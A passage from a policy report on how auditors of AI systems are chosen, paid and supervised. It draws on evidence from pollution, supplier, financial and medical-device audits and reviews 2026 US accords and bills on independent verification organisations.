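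When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the researchers didn't randomly assign the bonus. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks helped, since audit firms that had recently been re-checked at a factory under the old system reported more accurately afterwards at factories under that system.

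Duflo and colleagues could rule out that the new system simply attracted better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories that hadn't chosen them.

No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment. The calculation above gives a reason to expect that it matters, but the Gujarat results don't prove that it would work without the re-checks and the adequate fee.

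### How far Gujarat carries to AI

An AI auditor who hopes for next year's contract has the same conflict of interest as a pollution auditor, but removing it could have a much smaller effect. Pollution audits in Gujarat sold for less than they cost to do properly, so there was a lot of false reporting to eliminate. An established firm with a valuable reputation may be more honest to begin with. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with a few large auditors, but they think recent American history shows that it isn't enough without oversight.

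Smoke measurements are also easier to re-check than some AI audits. Two engineers can measure the same chimney a week apart and compare numbers, and a second laboratory could re-check the CV tool by running the name test on new CVs. But two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon, and a bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will say. On such questions, re-checkers would do better to verify that the auditors did the work they described.

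Gujarat had dozens of firms that could measure a standard list of pollutants in a day. Far fewer firms can examine a frontier AI developer, and they may need weeks to learn how its systems fit together. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for more than a year, so that a new one doesn't have to start again each time.

The factories also cleaned up because they faced a regulator that could have their electricity cut off. An honest report that goes only to an AI company's own board might change much less. The Gujarat results are good evidence that independent assignment, proper fees and re-checks can together make auditors more truthful, but weaker evidence that more truthful audits would make AI systems safer.

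### When the supplier pays but doesn't choose

In Gujarat, the researchers simultaneously changed who chose the auditor and who paid. Audits of working conditions give some idea of the effect of payment alone. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large firm did all the audits, which checked whether suppliers followed their customers' codes of conduct. The customer paid for some of them, while the supplier or its agent paid for the rest.

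When the supplier or agent paid, the auditors recorded 8% fewer violations, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the supplier before. But a team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

The researchers compared audits of the same supplier, so fixed differences between good and bad factories can't explain these results. They also adjusted for how many times each supplier had been audited, since factories tend to improve. But this wasn't an experiment, so something else may have differed between the audits. No one re-checked the factories either, so fewer recorded violations could in principle mean a fairer report.

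The 8% is much smaller than the 80% in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things in different industries, but who chose the auditor may also matter. The customers nearly always decided who would pay for the audit, and the suppliers probably seldom chose the auditor, so a supplier could be paying for the audit without being able to switch auditors. If so, having suppliers pay does modest harm, and letting them choose the auditor does more.

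In Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel also review other research on outside monitors. Monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the company, can sell it other services, are paid directly by it, have less training, or face more competition.

That last finding raises a concern about Fathom's plan to have IVOs compete for developers' business. Competition normally pushes firms to serve their customers better, but an audit firm's customer is the developer, who may want a quick pass.

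### Shopping for a AAA rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades. The value of those securities collapsed along with the housing market.

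A bank that shops around for ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 30% chance of mistakenly giving a bad security the top grade, and their mistakes are independent. If the bank asks all three and publishes only the highest grade, the bad security gets the top grade 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). An AI developer could do the same by hiring three evaluators and mentioning only the one with the most favorable result.

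There is evidence that credit rating agencies' own interests mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of complex bundles of debt in which an agency's internal surveillance team judged risk more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team. Another study compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

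In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required issuers to pay credit rating agencies upfront. An agency could collect its fee even if the issuer disliked the rating, but the issuer could still take its next security to another agency.

### What the usual remedies leave in place

Most rules on auditor independence still let the client choose its auditor. They either reduce what the auditor gains by being lenient or make it more likely to be caught. The example of the audit firm with the $200,000 contract shows roughly how much effect each approach can have.

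| Remedy | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No selling advice to audited clients | The auditor can't lose a larger consulting contract over a bad report | The audit contract itself |
| Rotation | The relationship has a fixed end | The client picks the successor |
| Cooling-off period | The auditor's staff can't move straight to a job with the client | The firm still wants to keep the client |
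| No result-dependent fees | A pass pays no more than a fail | Repeat business |
| A levy to fund an overseer | The overseer can afford to inspect more audits | The client still chooses and pays |
| Assignment by a regulator | Pleasing the client no longer wins the next contract | Skipped work, and an incompetent or biased regulator |
| A pooled fund with assignment | The client neither chooses nor pays directly | Skipped work, and influence over the fund |

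A ban on auditors selling advice to the companies they audit matters most when the advice brings in more money than the audit. If the firm also sells the developer $1 million of consulting a year, and the same 50 percentage points apply, leniency is worth $600,000 to the firm. The ban reduces that to $100,000. US law restricts the services financial auditors can sell to companies they audit, and certifiers of AI management systems face a similar ban.

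Rotation helps most near the end of an auditor's term with a client, when few or no future fees from that client are at stake. Even then, a firm known for strict reports may struggle to find its next client. The Gujarat factories already had a three-year limit on how long they could keep an auditor, but the false reports continued. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it.

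Rotating auditors within the same firm is a cheaper option. Short and colleagues recommend it because returning auditors recorded fewer violations. The developer gets new auditors, but the firm has as much reason as before to keep the client.

A cooling-off period before evaluators can join a developer they have audited reduces a personal conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes to work for a frontier developer next year has a reason to avoid offending it, even if her employer is willing to lose the contract. The period should be long enough that she can't plan around it, but a very long one might discourage good researchers from becoming auditors.

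The US solution for financial audits is mainly to watch the auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Public companies and brokers must pay a fee to fund it, but companies still hire their own auditors. The PCAOB tries to move an audit firm from the 2% row of the first table towards the 10% row.

A regulator can also choose the auditor and have the company pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order an independent review of a financial firm by a "skilled person". The firm pays whether it or the authority appoints the reviewer, but a reviewer appointed by the authority has little to gain from pleasing the firm.

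### A common fund, and the case against it

Kalkar and colleagues would separate AI developers from their evaluators altogether. Their proposal would legally require developers to pay an evaluation fee into a common fund, with higher fees for systems that need more evaluation work. One body would decide which IVOs are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would pay the IVOs and assign them to developers. Neither developers nor IVOs would help govern the administrator.

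IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and disclose their conflicts would first reject plans that weren't technically good enough, then compare the costs of the rest. A developer could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay in stages as the IVO completed the work. It would pay nothing extra for a favourable result or for a longer list of failures, since either bonus could bias the audit.

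The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could block its use. This comes closest to the re-checks in Gujarat.

Cost is the obvious objection. At Brundage and colleagues' rough price of $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, auditing ten developers would cost about $4.5 million. Fully repeating two of those audits would add $900,000, and the fund would need staff. But the developers would have to pay for the audits anyway, so the reform adds only the cost of the repeats and the administration. That is a small sum for frontier developers, but it would be a burden for the invented CV company, which is a good reason for the sliding scale and for reserving compulsory audits for systems that could do serious harm.

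Developers could also argue that they know better than any committee who is competent to examine their models. This is the strongest objection while there are so few good evaluators, and a purely random draw would sometimes send a cybersecurity specialist to test a medical chatbot. The proposal addresses this by approving each IVO for particular kinds of work. Assignment also works with a small pool, because choosing at random between even two qualified firms gives neither a reason to please the developer.

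The fund could also fall under the influence of the industry or of politicians. That would affect every audit, whereas under the client-pays model a developer can corrupt only its own. The proposal's published accounts and yearly outside audit would make this harder, but the committee would still have a lot of discretion over who gets the work. A lottery would give lobbyists less to influence. A sensible compromise would be for the committee to list the qualified firms for each job and choose among them by public draw.

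Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, which could benefit from guaranteed funding. Nobody has tried their whole scheme on AI, but parts of it resemble American drug regulation. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials, and the companies can't choose a friendlier reviewer.

A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up, but its funders could more easily cut off the money. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content Meta removes. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and the trustees have to agree before a contract ends early, so Meta can't dismiss a critic on its own. But the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

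### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Desai explains that the companies agreed to monitor risks, set up controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams are supposed to address the risks they identify, and an independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings and the response.

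The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed that by 31 December it will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

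The companies hire the auditors, and the published commitments don't give anyone else a say in the choice. The companies also have to hire them a month before the standards for the controls are due. An auditor could therefore sign a contract without knowing the standards it will apply, because the company is still writing them. If the standards turned out to be vague, the auditor would be in a weak position to complain.

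Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls and give it a narrow task, another could pay assessors it had no ties to to search the whole company for problems, and both would have kept the promise. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to submit to independent quality reviews. These rules are reasonable, though her own firm would probably do well under them.

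The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 30 December, agree to a slow schedule and meet every published date without receiving any findings.

In the earlier calculation, leniency was no longer profitable once a supervisor caught more than 5% of it. The commitments don't provide for anyone to re-check the auditors' work, so the chance of discovery would depend mostly on journalists, whistleblowers and accidents. The auditors may still do excellent work, especially if they care about their reputations, but outsiders would have little way to distinguish it from a lenient audit.

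The companies could fix some of this without a new law. The independent board committee could choose the auditor, instead of the managers whose work is being audited. The company could sign a single three-year contract that it can't cancel over an unwelcome finding, and publish the auditor's name, its fee and any other business between them. Better still, the six companies could agree on a list of qualified auditors and let someone outside the industry draw each company's auditor from it at random.

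Kalkar and colleagues are harsher, calling the accord an endorsement of self-regulation that risks devaluing independent verification. Six rivals agreeing to accept outside auditors is progress, but the accord doesn't settle who those auditors answer to.

### Evaluators inside the company

Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to "embedding" independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges, so that the evaluators could examine models before release. Anthropic then joined with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice.

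Developers have often given outside evaluators too little information and very little time. Embedding auditors at the company addresses this, because they can ask an engineer what a strange result means and notice that a model has changed since last week.

But working inside the company also makes the evaluator more dependent on it. The company decides whom to let in and on what terms, and it could decline to renew the arrangement. A non-profit evaluator may refuse all fees from developers, but if its research and donations depend on seeing unreleased models, losing access could hurt it as much as losing a contract would hurt an audit firm.

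Evaluators who spend every day with the people whose work they are judging may come to agree with them about which problems are serious. In the supplier audits, returning auditors recorded 4% fewer violations, even though they had visited only occasionally. Nobody has measured the effect of working side by side for a year.

The Center for Democracy and Technology lists embedding evaluators within developers as one of several current models, alongside independent audits, independent verification organizations (IVOs) and government testing. Embedding can be combined with the other models. For example, an outside body could choose the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and replace them every two years, while the developer provided desks and access. The arrangement could also require the company to get someone else's consent before removing an evaluator early, as with Meta's Oversight Board.

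Without such protections, embedded evaluators are more like well-informed advisers than auditors. They can help a developer find faults before release, which may prevent more harm than a formal audit done too late. But a certifier shouldn't count their approval as independent evidence while the developer can still remove them.

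## Who checks the certifiers

Choosing auditors by public draw and paying them from a common fund can remove their reason to please developers, but it can't make them careful or competent. Checking for care and competence is the job of the bodies that oversee certifiers. An employer who relies on the CV company's certificate also relies on those bodies, usually without knowing their names.

### Accreditors, their peers and the state

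A firm that wants to certify AI management systems can apply to an accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States. The accreditor reads the firm's procedures, checks its auditors' qualifications, reviews past audit files and sends an assessor to watch the auditors work with a client. Accreditation covers only the standards listed in it, so a firm accredited for information security has to apply again for AI. The accreditor rechecks the firm regularly and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

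EU law gives each member state a single national accreditor, which may not seek a profit or compete with those of other member states. In the United States, several private accreditors compete for certifiers' fees, so a certifier that finds one too strict can try another. Accreditors therefore have an incentive to be lenient with the certifiers that pay them, as certifiers do with their own clients.

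Accreditors also examine each other. Every few years, a team from other countries' accreditors visits each one, reads its files and watches its staff assess a certifier. Accreditors that pass can join an arrangement, now run by Global Accreditation Cooperation, whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Peers understand the work, and they have a reason to be strict because one bad member makes everyone's accreditations less credible. But they may hold back criticism of an accreditor whose staff could later evaluate them.

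Governments can also designate a certifier, which gives it legal powers that accreditation alone doesn't. A non-government body can also approve certifiers. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, a non-profit that has long accredited American engineering degrees. They would bar the approving body from conducting evaluations, because a body that did both would be supervising its own competitors.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands

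ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify AI management systems, came out in July 2025. AWS and Snowflake had their certificates by then, so their certifiers worked under the general rules for all management systems, which don't mention AI.

The new rulebook requires the audit team as a whole to understand how organisations build and use AI, what can go wrong, and how to assess the effects on people. Team members can divide this expertise, with one knowing machine learning and another the law, for example. The people who review applications and make certification decisions also need relevant knowledge to tell a good audit file from a bad one.

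Certifiers must keep checking for threats to their impartiality, including from their own owners and finances. The general rules also apply the ban on advising clients to individuals, so anyone who has advised a client on its management system cannot take part in that client's audits for two years.

The certifier also has to work out how long each audit needs and record its reasons. The calculation starts from the number of people whose work the management system covers, then adjusts for factors such as the complexity and risk of the AI. This matters because audit time is the easiest thing to cut when certifiers compete on price. An auditor working alone for five seven-hour days has about 55 minutes for each of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, with no time left for the rest of the standard.

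An accreditor can easily check whether a certifier did this calculation, but will find it much harder to check whether the auditor used the 55 minutes well.

### Europe's notified bodies

Under the EU's AI Act, a certifier with legal powers is called a notified body. To become one, a certifier applies to an authority in its own country, normally with an accreditation certificate. If the authority approves, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the applicant has no accreditation.

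A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't help to design, sell or use high-risk AI systems, or give advice that would compromise its independence. It needs permanent access to enough staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI and data. It also needs good cybersecurity, and liability insurance unless the state covers the risk. It may subcontract work if the client agrees, but it remains fully responsible and must know enough to judge the subcontractor's results.

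These rules affect a limited range of systems. Notified bodies deal mainly with some biometric systems and with AI inside products such as medical devices, while companies that sell hiring tools assess themselves.

If a notified body loses its designation, the certificates it issued properly can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the certified system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it. This is fair to clients who did nothing wrong. It also makes withdrawing a designation a more credible threat, because an authority can do it without forcing every system the body certified off the market at once.

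### The PIP breast implants

Europe had notified bodies for medical devices long before it had them for AI. The worst failure of that system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. In 1997 PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system, which let PIP put the CE mark on its implants and sell them across Europe.

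PIP had told TÜV that it filled the implants with a medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier. For years PIP filled most of them with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. Between November 1998 and January 2008, TÜV visited the factory eight times and announced every visit in advance. Before the auditors came, staff hid the industrial silicone and its paperwork. TÜV never tested an implant from the production line or inspected the company's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

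After reports of unusually frequent ruptures, French regulators inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial silicone. By then an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women around the world had PIP implants. PIP went into liquidation, and its founder later received a prison sentence for fraud.

TÜV's defence was that it had done what the law required. The medical devices directive obliged it to examine PIP's quality system and design documents, and to inspect the company periodically to make sure it was applying the approved system. The directive also said that notified bodies "may" make unannounced visits and test products during them, but TÜV chose not to.

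Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required. In February 2017 the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the directive was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when a negligent notified body owed them compensation.

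National courts then reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she hadn't shown that TÜV had ignored any warning signs. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent and liable to some of the women who had sued in France.

The EU changed its rules without waiting for the courts. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years and tightened the supervision of notified bodies. The Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires at least one unannounced audit every five years, with tests on samples from production. For the highest-risk devices, including breast implants, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material bought match the quantities of finished devices. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority when it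 assesses a would-be notified body.

The AI Act applies only part of this lesson. It requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits and lets them run extra tests, but its rules for these audits don't require any to be unannounced. This leaves unannounced audits optional, much as the old directive's "may" did. An AI company could hide a second model more easily than PIP hid drums of silicone. The nearest equivalent to PIP's purchase records would be the logs showing which model answered real customers.

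### How to inspect an auditor

PIP's paperwork was in order, so a supervisor who read only TÜV's paperwork would probably have passed TÜV too. Supervisors have a few ways to check more than the paperwork.

Accreditors most often check certifiers by witnessing an audit. An experienced assessor who sits in on the interviews can quickly tell whether an auditor understands the answers. But everyone in the room knows the assessor is watching, so a witnessed audit shows how well the auditors can work, which may be better than how they usually work.

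Proficiency tests give auditors a case with known answers. For the CV tool, a supervisor could build a copy that shortlists CVs with South Asian-sounding names at exactly 0.90 times the usual rate and send it to every laboratory that sells the name test. A laboratory that reports 0.97 has missed most of the gap. For management audits, the supervisor could plant 20 faults in a mock company's records. A team that finds 14 has detected 70% of them, but with only 20 faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

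Kalkar and colleagues suggest putting such tests into routine work where possible, so that evaluators can't tell which cases are real. A laboratory that tests software might never notice a fake case, but a fake company with offices and staff to interview would be much harder to arrange.

The best-developed model for re-checking real audits comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts and then collapsed, which shows, as the Transparency Coalition points out, that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But the threat of ruin hadn't made Andersen careful enough. In 2002 Congress responded by creating the PCAOB, the board that oversees US company auditors.

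Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to review, mostly ones with a high risk of error and some at random, and the firm has no say. Within each audit, they concentrate on the hardest parts, such as how a bank estimated its losses on bad loans. They read the working papers and ask the audit team what evidence it had, but they don't repeat the whole audit.

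The PCAOB then publishes a report that describes the deficient audits but doesn't name the clients. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's internal quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then, so the firm has a strong reason to act in time.

In these inspections in 2024, inspectors concluded that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% the year before. That rate overstates the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But these were established firms with detailed standards and decades of practice, so there's little reason to expect AI auditors to do better in their first years. Without inspections, nobody would know how often their opinions lacked enough evidence.

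In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux tested whether inspections improve audits by comparing foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so the inspectors could reach only some of these auditors. Those they could reach were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

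Inspections only work if the firm can't predict which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from a former PCAOB employee KPMG had hired. They used the lists to recheck the working papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case.

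Kalkar and colleagues want a similar system for IVOs. The supervisor would review a mix of randomly chosen jobs, high-stakes jobs and jobs that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An IVO that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and repeated failures would stop it from getting new work.

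### California designates and registers

American lawmakers spent 2026 deciding who may call themselves an AI auditor. California passed two laws. SB 813 offers auditors a voluntary badge, while AB 1405 requires anyone who sells certain audits to register.

GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The IVO must not depend on that company for its operations or management, and the company must not control the IVO's conclusions.

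The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must consider failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, inadequate documentation, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence, and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding. But the law doesn't require the agency to re-check any assessments, so the agency could struggle to discover most of these faults unless someone complains. An earlier version would have set up a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't include one.

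From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the term covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary audit against an international standard may fall outside it.

To register, an auditor supplies contact details, a list of any accreditations, a description of its services and an account of its procedures, including the basis for any claims that those procedures are accurate. Nobody has to test the auditor's competence. The law bans auditors with financial, business or employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or assign to an audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months,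 worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

The rule for people moving in the other direction is much weaker. Earlier drafts would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids seeking, negotiating or accepting a job during the audit, so an auditor can apply to the company as soon as the audit ends. Under a stricter US rule for financial audits, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year.

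An auditor who violates any part of AB 1405 can be removed from the register and referred to the state's attorney general. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors can't punish employees who do so. Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

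The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version of the register at $5 million to $10 million a year. The agency can charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which would be a small expense for a large accounting firm but more than a small research group could afford.

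### Pilots, licences and a draft without one

From October 2027, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that ends in March 2031. Applicants name the harms they will verify against, and propose an acceptable level of risk and a way to measure it. This avoids waiting for a standards committee, but the department has to spot applicants whose standards are too lax, and the law gives it no dedicated budget for the pilot.

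The commissioner can remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the type of harm that the IVO's programme was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material flaw in the IVO's methods. The second condition is sensible because even a careful IVO will sometimes pass a model that causes harm. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, which leaves only 15 months to see any results.

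The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directed a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) was feasible and, if so, whether a state agency could license them. The report was due by 1 November 2026, and the state set aside $25,000 for it, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027. Illinois requires yearly audits of frontier developers but does not name a body to approve the auditors.

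Cybersecurity Dive reported that a June 2026 draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have had a federal AI centre approve IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues note that it would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That protection would have encouraged firms to enter a risky new market, but it would also have prevented victims from suing a certifier that was merely negligent, as the Paris court found the certifier in the PIP case to be.

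The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. The act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed IVO. Smaller frontier developers above a lower threshold would need only a yearly compliance audit by a competent third party, who would not need a licence. Before licensing an IVO, a new Commerce Department official would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its assessment plan was adequate.

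The official would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risks acceptably. In that last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't carried out.

This gives IVOs a strong reason to put bad news in writing. But disasters are too rare to show which IVOs are careless. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of a failure that would end its IVO's licence. An IVO with three clients would then lose its licence about once every 33 years. If its sloppy work doubled the risk, it would still last about 17 years on average. The supervisor therefore has to examine the work itself, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to set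 up the office responsible for this. The bill would, however, require the head of Congress's audit agency to report every year on whether IVOs were still independent, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would not require evaluators to have a licence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify their own fitness for the job and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the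 least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

| Scheme | What an examiner needs | Who judges its competence beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Designation, if it wants the title of IVO | A state agency |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Registration, for audits of compliance with state law | Nobody |
| Connecticut (pilot, from October 2027) | Approval as one of at most five IVOs | The consumer protection department |
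| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A federal licence, to assess the largest developers | A Commerce Department official |
| Anthropic's draft | Registration | The evaluator itself |

There is a reasonable case against licences. They can keep out newcomers while evaluators are scarce, and they give a hostile government a way to punish an evaluator or the developer that depends on it. But registration without a licence needs later inspections to make up for the missing check at the start. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after criticism. Hashim describes a specific promise only about the wording on state laws, and a suggestion that later proposals would deal with some of the other issues.

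### "Who checks the checkers?"

Sceptics object that if certifiers need accreditors because nobody can simply trust them, then accreditors need someone to check them too, and so on. People eventually have to trust a body that nobody checks, the sceptics argue, so they might as well trust the certifier.

The objection holds for many real layers. Suppose a certifier misses a serious fault, and three further bodies each have an even chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, all three miss it only one time in eight. But if all three work from the certifier's file, and the fault isn't in the file, they miss it every time. This is roughly what happened with PIP. Surgeons relied on the CE mark, and TÜV relied on documents that PIP had prepared, so each new signature made people more confident even though it added no evidence.

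Extra layers of oversight can do harm if they make people less careful. An auditor who expects an accreditor to catch mistakes may check less thoroughly, and the accreditor may assume the auditor has already checked.

An extra layer of oversight is useful when it brings evidence that the people it oversees didn't select. The French inspectors gathered such evidence when they went to PIP's factory, as did the engineering colleges in Gujarat when they measured the same chimneys again. This kind of check doesn't need an equally large check above it, because anyone who doubts the second reading can take a third. If the readings keep agreeing, there's little reason to dispute them.

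A supervisor doesn't have to examine every audit either. In the earlier example of the audit firm with a $200,000 contract, leniency stopped being profitable once the chance of discovery passed 5%. If re-checks expose half of the lenient reports they cover, the supervisor needs to re-check just over one audit in ten. The body above the supervisor has even less to do. It can confirm that the re-checks took place, that the audit firms didn't know which jobs would be re-checked, and that bad results had consequences.

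Re-checking is harder for AI than for smoke, because a second team may miss the same problems as the first. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and frontier developers' staff move in the same social circles and think about risk in similar ways. Two such teams could agree and both be wrong. Supervisors could reduce this risk by choosing re-checkers with different training and by comparing verdicts with problems that later appeared in use.

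The chain of oversight also has to end with someone who can act and has something to lose by not acting. The PCAOB answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which answers to Congress, and injured investors can also sue auditors. A peer group of accreditors has less at stake, because the people harmed by a bad certificate are rarely its members or customers.

California has to choose how to spend its $5 million or more a year. An agency could spend all of it collecting 500-word descriptions and updating a website. The same money would pay for repeating eleven limited audits of frontier systems in full, at the midpoint of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate, or parts of many more if the agency repeated only a few tests from each audit.

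## Whether audit results should be published

A supervisor with a few million dollars a year can re-check only a small share of audits. If companies publish the results, customers, rivals, journalists and academics can check some of the others at no cost to the supervisor. But a company that expects strangers to read its audit may tell the auditors less, and some findings would help criminals. The benefits and harms depend on which parts of an audit are published and who can read them.

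### What there is to publish

"Publishing an audit" can mean anything from adding one line to a website to releasing 200 pages of evidence.

| What the company publishes | What a reader can check | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The audit's existence, with the date and the auditor's name | Whether anyone audited the company, and whether it has changed auditors | How the audit went |
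| The verdict | Whether the company passed | How narrowly, and on what evidence |
| The scope and method | Whether the audit covered the version the reader uses, and whether the tests could have caught the faults that worry them | What the tests found |
| The findings | Which requirements the company missed, and by how much | Whether the evidence supports the findings |
| The full report | Whether the auditor's reasoning holds up | Anything the auditor never saw |
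| Refusals, withdrawals and abandoned audits | Whether a clean result came after several bad ones | The reason, unless someone gives it |

Different readers need different amounts of detail from an audit. An employer about to spend £100,000 on a CV-screening tool might read an 80-page report and sign a confidentiality agreement to get it. A rejected applicant is more likely to read one page, and a regulator may need the evidence behind the report as well.

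Companies have the weakest excuse for hiding refused certificates and abandoned audits, because disclosing them reveals no trade secrets. The hypothetical CV company failed its first audit against the standard, retrained the tool and then got a certificate. It did nothing wrong by keeping the first report private, but outsiders would have seen the same certificate if it had left the tool unchanged and hired new auditors until one passed it.

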